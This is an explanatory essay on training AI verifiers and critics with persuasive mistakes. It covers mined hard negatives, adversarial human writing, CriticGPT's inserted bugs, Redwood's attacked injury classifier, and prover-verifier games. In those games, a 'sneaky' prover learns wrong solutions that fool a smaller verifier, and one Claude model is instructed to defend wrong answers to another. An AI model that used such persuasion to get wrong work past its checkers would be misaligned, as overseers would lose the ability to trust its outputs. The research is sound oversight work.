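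Training on mined passages can help or harm a model. It harmed RocketQA's model until the team filtered the passages, but it improved the model in *Condenser* (2021) without filtering. Thakur and colleagues compared ways of repairing the data by measuring the average ranking score over 16 search tasks. A small model scored 0.508 with the original data, 0.511 when they removed relevant passages mislabelled as irrelevant, and 0.515 when they relabelled those passages as relevant. A larger model scored 0.504, 0.502 and 0.518, respectively. Relabelling probably worked better because it gave the models more examples of relevant passages.

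We should expect lower error rates than these in mathematics, where the developer at least checks each final answer before calling it wrong. But the mechanism is the same, and with a better ranking model, more of the top-ranked "mistakes" are likely to be right.

### What a verifier learns from mislabelled answers

A right answer marked wrong has no flaw for the verifier to find. The verifier can reduce its loss on that answer only by memorising it, lowering its scores in general, or penalising some other feature, such as notation or polish. Misgraded hard negatives therefore train the verifier in habits the developer wants to avoid. They are also convincing right answers, which the verifier most needs to rank highly in best-of-n selection.

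Experiments with random label errors may underestimate this harm. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with flawed ones still labelled correct, and the verifier's average score on ProcessBench fell only from 64.31 to 61.95. But the harm here comes from the opposite error, correct solutions labelled as flawed, and the experiment didn't concentrate its errors among the answers the verifier scored highest.

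In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a way of selecting data that does concentrate label errors. Their data came from visual reasoning problems. To label a step, a model continued the solution from that point 16 times, and the step counted as right if even one continuation reached the correct answer. Steps with very few successes were often wrong but labelled right, because the model happened to recover later.

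The team trained verifiers on three subsets, each with a quarter of the data. One was random, one had the solutions with the lowest success rates, and one favoured solutions that mixed right and wrong steps. The share of steps labelled wrong was 3.6% in the random subset, 12.6% in the low-success subset and 11.0% in the mixed subset. Verifiers trained on the low-success and mixed subsets both beat those trained on the random one, but the mixed subset worked best, so extra mistakes helped and unreliable labels reduced the benefit. A selection rule that favoured both mixed steps and reliable labels matched training on the full set with 10% of the data.

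The team's analysis helps to explain the cost. Suppose that a step is right with probability q, given what the verifier can see, and that labels flip at random at a rate η. For a verifier that already has the best possible weights, the average squared push from one step is proportional to

(1 − 4η)·q(1 − q) + η.

With clean labels, a clear-cut step (q near 0 or 1) has almost no push, and a fully ambiguous one (q = 0.5) has a push of 0.25. If 14% of labels are flipped (η = 0.14), the clear-cut step's push rises to 0.14, all of it from label noise. The formula assumes that labels flip equally often in both directions, but every misgraded hard negative is a correct answer marked wrong. Their pushes therefore don't cancel out and can leave the verifier with a lasting bias.

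PRM800K's labellers saw the correct final answer, so they could recognise a solution that the automatic check had misgraded. But they also knew when a solution's final answer was wrong, which may have made them more likely to mark a correct step as incorrect. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Some of those errors may come from selecting solutions that look right, but labelling mathematics step by step is difficult even without that selection.

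An easier safeguard is to have a stronger model recheck the mined answers. RocketQA did this with a slower, more accurate model and kept only the passages that model confidently rejected. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another option, which is to choose negatives that are neither too hard nor too easy. Both methods remove mislabelled answers, but they also remove the most persuasive errors. An error that the stronger model also accepts will drop out of the training set or, if the developer relabels it, enter the set as a right answer. To catch those errors, someone has to work through the problem again, as the physicists did for Chandra and colleagues.

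## What happens when people write the mistakes to fool the verifier?

Mining can only find mistakes that a generator makes. A person can instead study where a verifier fails and write mistakes that exploit those failures. The writer knows where each mistake is, so the developer also gets a label and a description of the flaw. But people may write only a narrow range of mistakes, and their writing may contain cues that give the mistakes away.

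### Fooling a model on purpose

Language researchers worked out this method on other tasks. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used it for natural language inference, where a model reads a short text and decides whether a second sentence is definitely true, definitely false or neither. Each writer received a text and a label, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but fooled the model. The writer saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try up to ten times (five in the first round). Other people then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. The team collected three rounds of examples, training a stronger model between rounds.

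The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of the sentences, but the checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only 9.5%. So about half of the writers' apparent successes in fooling the model were doubtful, much as some mined "mistakes" turn out to be right answers. Confirmed examples were also far more useful for training than the same number of unconfirmed ones.

Training on all three rounds raised the accuracy of one model, RoBERTa, on the new test sets from 32.8% (about the same as guessing) to 53.7%. Its accuracy on an older, ordinary test hardly changed. The training data still included the older datasets and the sentences that had failed to fool the model.

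Training a model only on examples written to fool a model can make it worse on ordinary ones. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), people wrote questions about a passage that a model would answer wrongly, working against three models of increasing strength. The team then trained RoBERTa separately on 10,000 ordinary questions and on 10,000 from each of the three sets. They tested it on ordinary questions, scoring the overlap between its answers and the right ones from 0 to 100. RoBERTa scored 82.8 after training on ordinary questions, and 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions written against the weakest, middle and strongest models. Adding the questions written to fool the models to a full ordinary training set caused no such loss.

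Stronger models were fooled by questions that looked less like ordinary ones. A developer who asks people to fool a steadily improving verifier should expect the same drift. Some of the questions also exploited quirks of a single training run. The adversarial questions for BERT, the middle model, were selected because it got them wrong, but copies trained on the same data from a different random start got about 19% of them exactly right.

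### A randomised comparison

These studies compared datasets that different people had written at different times. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that difference by randomly assigning crowdworkers to one of three groups. Two groups wrote questions to fool a model, either BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a $0.15 bonus for each success. The third wrote questions with no model to fool. The three groups, 741 people in total, worked from the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay.

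The team built two training sets from the questions written by the group that tried to fool BERT. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions. A third set came from the ordinary group. All three had the same number of questions on each passage, 11,300 in total. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set, averaged over the three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI* and over 12 datasets from elsewhere. The last two columns show the results after the team added 23,100 existing ordinary questions to the training data.

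| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Outside datasets | Adversarial tests, with added data | Outside datasets, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Tried to fool BERT | 33.5% | 42.6% | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but worsened them on most other data. When BERT itself was trained, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the 12 outside datasets. The main exception was DROP, a dataset whose writers had also tried to fool a model.

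Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. The random selection did just as well on adversarial tests and lost little elsewhere, especially once the team added ordinary questions. This is probably because the questions that fool a model cluster around its weaknesses. Among 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the random selection and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask for them. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit, which would limit this clustering.

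These models answered questions, whereas a verifier judges answers, and all of them are small and old by current standards. But the study suggests that if people write both the training and test mistakes to fool a verifier, its test score can rise while its performance on ordinary mistakes falls.

### The tells that writers leave

People can leave clues to the correct label in what they write even when they aren't trying to fool anyone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on a large inference dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence written by a crowdworker follows from a given text. They hid the text, which should have made the task impossible, but the classifier still got 67% of the labels right. Always choosing the most common label would have got 34%.

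The crowdworkers had taken shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the texts described dogs. To write a true sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions did. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

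Models trained on the dataset relied on these patterns. The best of the three models got 93.4% right on the examples that the simple classifier could solve and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy examples may not solve the problem, because it can create new patterns. If a developer removes every false sentence containing "no", the word appears only in the other two classes and becomes a sign that a sentence isn't false. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing such features across the labels.

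Better-qualified writers also leave patterns in their wording that help reveal which sentences are false. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found such patterns in sentences that physicians wrote about clinical notes, where false sentences often said that the patient was in good health. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models also leave such patterns, and a classifier that learns one model's patterns works better on other models' writing than on human writing.

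The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial writing replaces old tells with new ones, even though a model that relies on tells is easy to fool. A classifier that saw only the second sentence and had trained on older data scored about 33% or less on the new test sets, so the old tells no longer worked. After training on the new examples as well, the same kind of classifier scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. In the last two rounds, a model that could read both texts scored only about two points more. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test, which contained only examples that had fooled a model.

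They also kept some writers out of the training data to test whether the model had learned individual styles. After adversarial training, RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those writers' examples and 53.7% on the whole test, a difference they call negligible. But before that training it had scored slightly higher on those writers than on the whole test, so its accuracy rose by 16 points on the unfamiliar writers and 21 points overall. Most of the improvement carried over to new writers, but perhaps a quarter of it didn't.

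### A classifier under attack

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a safety filter in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their classifier read a short story excerpt with one new sentence and had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury. The classifier checked for injuries rather than correctness, so it isn't a verifier in the sense used here, but the training problem is similar.

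The classifier first trained on ordinary excerpts. Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After training on all three kinds of attack, the classifier was harder to fool. The average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

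A general tendency to reject more sentences doesn't explain this. On 100,000 ordinary examples, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the adversarial training, and it rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences before and 24.5% after. The team used the same rule to set a strict threshold for each version. This could have hidden a general rise in scores, but the two thresholds were almost identical.

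In a later reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research said the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising signs of its attackers' methods. Contractors had found a few simple tactics and repeated them, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates would have stopped those tactics from working and forced contractors to try others.

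Two follow-up results support this view. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier classified more than 99% of held-out examples from the third round as harmless, although most of them described injuries. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors' examples had been much subtler, because the contractors succeeded by lowering the score, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury ambiguous.

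The longer attack times aren't conclusive, since the classifier had trained on examples written both with and without the tool. A kind of attack absent from training would have been a better test. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and Redwood Research thought it lacked the capacity to learn much from the examples. A larger model might have learned more about injuries from the same data.

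### Inserting bugs for a critic

In the studies so far, each training example carried only a label. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also used the writer's knowledge of where the mistake was. They trained CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4 that quotes passages from a program and comments on the problems in them. Most of its training data came from a procedure they call tampering:

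1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if he or she had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs the current critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques alongside the description from step 1, and records whether each one mentions the bug and whether it includes nitpicks or invented problems.
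4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that it scores highly.

The second step is a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three runs is 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes this check 88% of the time, and one that it catches 80% of the time passes 49% of the time. The check mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always finds, so many of the remaining bugs aren't persuasive errors for that critic. The team didn't enforce the check strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

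The third step changes what training rewards. A verifier that only has to output "wrong" can be rewarded for detecting signs that an error was inserted, or for rejecting answers because they are polished. CriticGPT had to name the bug, and the contractor ranking its critique knew what the bug was. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), which concerns security testing, points out that inserted bugs may have unusual variable names or control flow that doesn't fit the rest of the program. Such signs might show CriticGPT where to look, but it would still have to work out what was wrong there.

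McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish tampered programs from untampered ones, to check for signs of tampering other than the bugs themselves. Small classifiers struggled, so the edits left no obvious signs. Larger ones did better, which could mean that they found subtler signs or that they found the bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, any signs it had learned were of little use, yet critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

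Tampering makes a critic more likely to learn to report errors whether or not they exist. Nearly every program in the critic's training data contained a bug, so the best critique was rarely that nothing was wrong. Only the rankings counteracted this, because the contractors had instructions to prefer accurate and concise critiques.

### Catching bugs and inventing them

On held-out programs with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more bugs than human reviewers, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the library involved.

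CriticGPT also reported nitpicks and invented bugs at a much higher rate than the human reviewers, though at a lower rate than ChatGPT with the same prompt. In one example, a program had to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. The same critique flagged the program for opening files only for reading, which wasn't a fault because the task didn't require anything else.

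Catching and inventing bugs tend to rise together, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. The team made this trade-off adjustable with a search at the time of use. The search generates 28 critiques of a program and picks the one with the highest value of

r + λ·k,

where r is the reward model's score, k is the number of passages that the critique flags, and λ is a number that the developer chooses. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs and invent more. This resembles lowering the criterion. People working with CriticGPT did better than any setting of λ. They deleted many of its comments, and their joint critiques covered about as many of the real problems with fewer invented ones.

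### From inserted bugs to natural ones

A critic that has learned to find flaws should also find bugs that nobody inserted. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that earlier detectors, trained on automatically inserted bugs, could score above 90% in tests, yet fewer than 10% of their warnings were right on real software. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs. The rarity of real bugs can by itself cause much of such a drop. Suppose a detector flags 90% of faulty code and 10% of sound code. Its warnings are right 90% of the time if half the code is faulty, but only 8% of the time if one piece in a hundred is.

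McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT-written programs in which a contractor had already found a natural bug. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's equally often. Preference is an indirect measure of bug-finding because it also reflects style and thoroughness. A comparison with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training provides better evidence. Without the search, CriticGPT's critiques of programs with natural bugs were more complete than that model's and contained fewer false complaints. General suspicion can't explain both improvements, so this is good evidence that CriticGPT had learned some ability to detect flaws. However, every program in the test had a bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would complain about correct code.

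The natural bugs in this test were also easier than the inserted ones. A contractor had already caught each of them, so the test left out any natural bug that its first reader had missed. Two smaller experiments tested harder cases, with opposite results.

In the first, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critic therefore seems to have found errors that had persuaded a person, in subjects where nobody had inserted bugs for it. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the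 critic had flagged, and a critique may persuade a reader that a sound answer is flawed.

In the second, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution and a convincing wrong one. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The bugs were natural persuasive errors like those that best-of-n selection brings up, so this failure matters more for verifiers than the success on easier bugs. It may reflect the critic's ability at the time more than its training, and models have since become much better at programming.

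Training on inserted bugs also narrowed what the critic looked for. Without the search, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted. The questions in the study by Kaushik and colleagues had narrowed in a similar way. None of the four lessons in the jacket example covers this outcome, in which a critic can genuinely learn to detect the flaws that people think of inserting but become worse at reporting the rest.

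### Whether the bugs had to be subtle

The team also trained critics only on programs without inserted bugs. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in automatic evaluations by GPT-4. But tampering makes bugs more common as well as harder to find, and it gives the contractor a description against which to judge each critique. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the errors being persuasive.

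McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bug descriptions made the difference. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a known bug to refer to. Without the descriptions, the reward model learned from noisier rankings. The paper doesn't include a critic trained on obvious inserted bugs with equally good descriptions, so we can't tell how much subtlety adds. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for telling the judge where the flaw is than for making the flaw persuasive.

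### Newer critics

Later studies have mostly inserted errors automatically, and their critics have generalized less well to natural errors. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of producing training critiques for the same maths problems and solutions. The critic trained on inserted bugs became less accurate as its training data grew, falling to 49.0%. A critic trained on critiques written after studying a correct solution had already reached 56.8% with 10,000 examples. The inserted bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables.

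*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) compared real and synthetic errors as training data for critic models, which look for places where an answer misquotes a table. The critics were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right. Training on real errors made by one model on one dataset raised the overall score from 69.5% to 78.2%, and the critic also did well on other models' answers. A critic trained on synthetic errors improved on answers from a familiar model or dataset but got worse on financial questions and on answers from a different type of model, which suggests that it had learned features peculiar to the synthetic data.

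*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that making inserted errors more like real ones would fix this. Models were trained to notice and correct errors inserted into worked solutions. For some models, the inserted errors closely matched the natural ones in kind and frequency. The trained models recognised inserted errors well, but they were much worse at recognising and correcting errors that a model had really made.

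A difference in the type of error can't easily explain that drop. Inserted errors may be easier to detect because they interrupt reasoning that was going well, whereas a model makes its own errors where it assigns the wrong step a high probability. If someone changes "25% of $60" to "25% of $80" in a correct jacket solution, the edit stands out to a model that would have written $60. A model that treats the two changes as cancelling out gets no such signal from its own answer. The human writers who worked against CriticGPT partly avoided this problem because they had to find edits that the critic sometimes missed. A program that inserts errors without consulting the verifier doesn't have that safeguard.

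## What happens when a model is trained to write the mistakes?

A developer can build in that safeguard by training the writer against the verifier. The writer, a language model, is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts one of its wrong answers. The verifier then trains on those answers, and the cycle repeats. The writer keeps adapting as the verifier improves, and the developer doesn't have to pay people to search for weaknesses. But nearly all of this writer's answers are wrong, so a verifier that recognises the writer can judge most of them correctly without checking them.

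Instructing a model to deceive is easier than training it to, but the model then gets no training on what works. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a plausible wrong answer to each of 198 hard science questions in a conversation with the verifier, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). According to the paper, these rates cover only two strategies and don't show the most a prover could achieve by adapting to the verifier.

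### Why the order of moves matters

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of training into a game. A prover sends a message arguing that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", whatever the truth. A weaker verifier reads the message and decides on an answer. The verifier's loss is the classification loss, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

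The aim is a verifier with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs:

- Completeness: some prover can convince the verifier whenever the true answer is "yes".
- Soundness: no prover can convince the verifier when the true answer is "no".

A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses the same terms for errors on single steps. Accepting a wrong step is a soundness error, and flagging a correct one is a completeness error. A learned verifier has to trade one against the other. If it becomes more suspicious of every step, it makes fewer soundness errors but more completeness errors.

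Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose that half of the true answers are "yes" and that the prover commits first. If its messages reveal the truth, the verifier learns to read them and assigns, say, 99% probability to the right answer each time. The prover's loss is then 0.01 when the answer is "yes" and 4.61 when it is "no", averaging 2.31. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% probability to each answer, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

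If the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule knowing that the prover will look for the best way around it, and a rule with a gap will do badly. For the jacket problem, the verifier might accept only solutions that state the price each percentage applies to and calculate each amount correctly. A prover arguing for $80 can't meet that rule, because 25% of $60 is $15.

Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the verifier has a rule that allows one. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise, it could pick a rule that gives the right answer to that one question and ignores the prover. If both players move at once, every complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is the useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

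### Freezing the verifier to expose a tell

Working out how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of compute, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks by alternating small updates. They were therefore searching for an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which may be a bad one. They point out that high accuracy during training doesn't show that the equilibrium is good, because the verifier may have learned the prover's "tell", a pattern that gives the prover away.

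They tested the verifier by freezing it and continuing to optimise against it. In one version they kept training the prover, and in the other they adjusted individual messages directly to make the verifier more likely to accept. A verifier that relies on the prover's old habits fails this test, because the optimisation can remove those habits and the frozen verifier can't learn new ones.

In one task, the verifier had to report the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells. It could look at only part of the grid, and the prover's message told it where to look. After training in the game, the frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false claim from the retrained prover. Against directly optimised messages it still scored 0.99 on false claims. A second verifier, which had trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false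 claim. (The paper's tables call these scores precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. They must be specificity, the share of false claims rejected, as the captions say.)

The verifier could easily check these claims once it looked in the right place. But it may be unable to recognise a flaw in a written solution even when the flaw is visible, and then a tell may be the only cue it can use.

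### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. According to OpenAI's *Prover Verifier Games Improve Legibility*, its summary of the project, the large and small models differed by about a factor of a thousand in pretraining compute. Each round had two phases:

1. A verifier trains on solutions by the untrained prover and by the provers from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.
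2. A prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. One model plays both roles, and its prompt tells it which to play. As the helpful prover it earns reward for convincing right solutions, and as the sneaky prover for convincing wrong ones.

Both models restart from their initial weights each round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. The verifier moves first within a round, which is the order the theory supports. But it learns from past provers without accounting for the next one, so the procedure only approximates the verifier-first game.

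The team compared two rewards that combine correctness with the verifier's score. The helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to write incorrect ones. The correctness-gated reward is the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. The signed reward compares the solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average gets the difference if it fits the role and minus the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. The table applies both rewards to four invented solutions by a sneaky prover, in a batch whose average score is zero.

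| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Right, convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −2 |

Both rewards rank a convincing wrong solution highest, but they rank the others differently. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover gains a lot from any wrong solution and can learn to be convincing later. Under the signed reward, a clumsy wrong solution scores slightly less than a convincing right one, so the prover has an incentive to keep writing convincingly while it searches for an error the verifier misses.

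### Do later verifiers resist new attackers?

With the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. This could have been a side effect of one network playing both roles. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new attackers that played only the sneaky role, and others that only maximised the verifier's score.

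The fresh attackers also tended to need more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After round 0, no sneaky attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kinds of attacker could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4.

A general drop in the verifier's scores can't explain the sneaky attackers' slower progress. They succeeded only when their wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change that comparison. Habits that give wrong solutions away could explain part of the slowdown. The fresh attackers started from the same base model, so they probably began with habits the verifier had already learned to penalise, and needed time to drop them.

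Another test used only the helpful prover's solutions, so recognising the sneaky prover could not help the verifier. The team took equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and had the verifier pick the best of n. Accuracy rose over the rounds, which is better evidence that the verifiers had learned something about flaws. But each verifier judged the helpful prover from its own round, and later helpful provers wrote clearer solutions, so the solutions may have become easier to judge.

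The team also adjusted the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data. Working with the signed reward and the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, they chose a mix for which robustness rose over the rounds. The upward trend in that setting is therefore partly a result of their choice, and the results at other sizes are more independent of it.

The method also depended on the size gap between the two models. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The team hadn't tuned the settings for these sizes, so tuning might change which gaps work.

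### When the two provers start to sound alike

In the verifier's training data, most right solutions come from the helpful prover and most wrong ones from the sneaky prover, so any feature that distinguishes the two provers also predicts the label. In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues tested for such a feature by training a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They repeated this for versions of the prover saved every 400 training steps, and measured how often the classifier correctly ranked a random pair of solutions, one from each prover. Guessing would score 0.5.

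With the signed reward, the classifier came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the two provers remained easy to separate in every round. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again from round 5.

The game can remove a tell because once the verifier relies on it, the next sneaky prover gets less reward for showing it. Suppose the sneaky prover in round 0 always opens with a long preamble. The next verifier learns to give preambles low scores, so reinforcement learning then favours wrong solutions without one. If this continues, the only differences left between the two provers are ones the verifier can't detect or the sneaky prover can't remove. For the jacket problem, a late sneaky solution might read: "The cut takes $20 off $80 and leaves $60. The rise adds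 25% of $80, which is $20. The jacket costs $80." It follows the right solution sentence by sentence but takes the 25% from the original price instead of the reduced one.

A persuasive wrong solution and the right solution form a matched pair, which doesn't reward a verifier for judging by style. A developer could write such pairs by hand, but the training game can produce them automatically and target the current verifier's weaknesses.

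Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the correctness-gated reward interrupts this process. Under that reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its verifier scores rose slowly. They hypothesize that the two roles settle early into distinct styles, which leaves the verifier with cues that don't help it learn correctness. The different rewards for clumsy mistakes fit this explanation. But the team used the training data mix they had tuned for the signed reward, and they acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped.

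For this game to teach a verifier to detect flaws, the tell must disappear or at least become unreliable. Until then, the verifier can use it to separate almost every pair by a wide margin without checking any mathematics. As the jacket calculation showed, a pair with a gap of 5 has almost no effect on training, so there is little pressure on the verifier to learn anything harder. It might still learn to find some flaws, but the training objective wouldn't require it.

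But the tell's disappearance doesn't prove that the verifier has learned to find flaws. A score near 0.5 rules out only the cues that a very small classifier can find in a small sample, and the verifier may notice others. The verifier also keeps training on solutions from earlier rounds, where the tell still works. And if the remaining flaws are too subtle for it, removing the tell leaves it with no useful cue. It may then give right and wrong solutions similar scores, having learned nothing from the new examples.

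The classifier's result and the robustness tests therefore have to agree. With the signed reward, they did. The two provers became hard to separate, fresh attackers needed more steps, and best-of-n selection improved. This is reasonable evidence that the verifiers learned some flaw detection on grade-school maths. The paper doesn't report how the verifiers score correct solutions in the sneaky prover's style, which would test more directly whether they distrust the style itself.

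The team also tried a version without roles. They trained a single prover to maximise the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right, then trained the next verifier on the prover's right and wrong solutions. Later verifiers generally resisted this kind of prover for longer, but they became more robust to sneaky attackers only in some cases.

### Subtler mistakes and the human test

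The sneaky prover's mistakes changed over the rounds. One early solution that scored highly explained a lemonade problem by speculating about the seller's relatives. A later solution was for a problem in which two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet and a gallon of paint covers 400. Its only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

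Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the solutions. The average rating of the sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, but the ratings of their worst portions stayed very low. The flaws had become more isolated but hadn't disappeared.

The evidence that these later mistakes also fool people is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but the team warns that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Tiredness could explain the fall, but practice can't easily explain it, because practice would normally make people better at spotting mistakes.

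The main study was much larger and randomly assigned solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. It included the helpful prover's solutions, which people judged more accurately in later rounds, but not the sneaky prover's. The claim that mistakes written to fool a small verifier also fool people therefore still needs a proper test.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

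Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate than a prover trained only to reach right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator is given the true answer and has to argue for a different one.

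The solver reached 57.0% on new grade-school problems and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached 22.3%. They suggest part of this gap may come from making the original prover answer without reasoning first, so the gap may overstate the benefit of separating the two jobs.

This arrangement makes the source of a solution less informative to the verifier. The faithful translator repeats the solver's mistakes, so at the solver's test accuracy about 43% of its solutions are wrong. If the training data contained equal numbers of faithful and sneaky solutions, a verifier that accepted every faithful one and rejected every sneaky one would be right about 78% of the time. It would miss only the solver's ordinary errors, and would need some other way to catch them. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, by contrast, the rule "helpful means right" becomes more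 reliable as the helpful prover improves.

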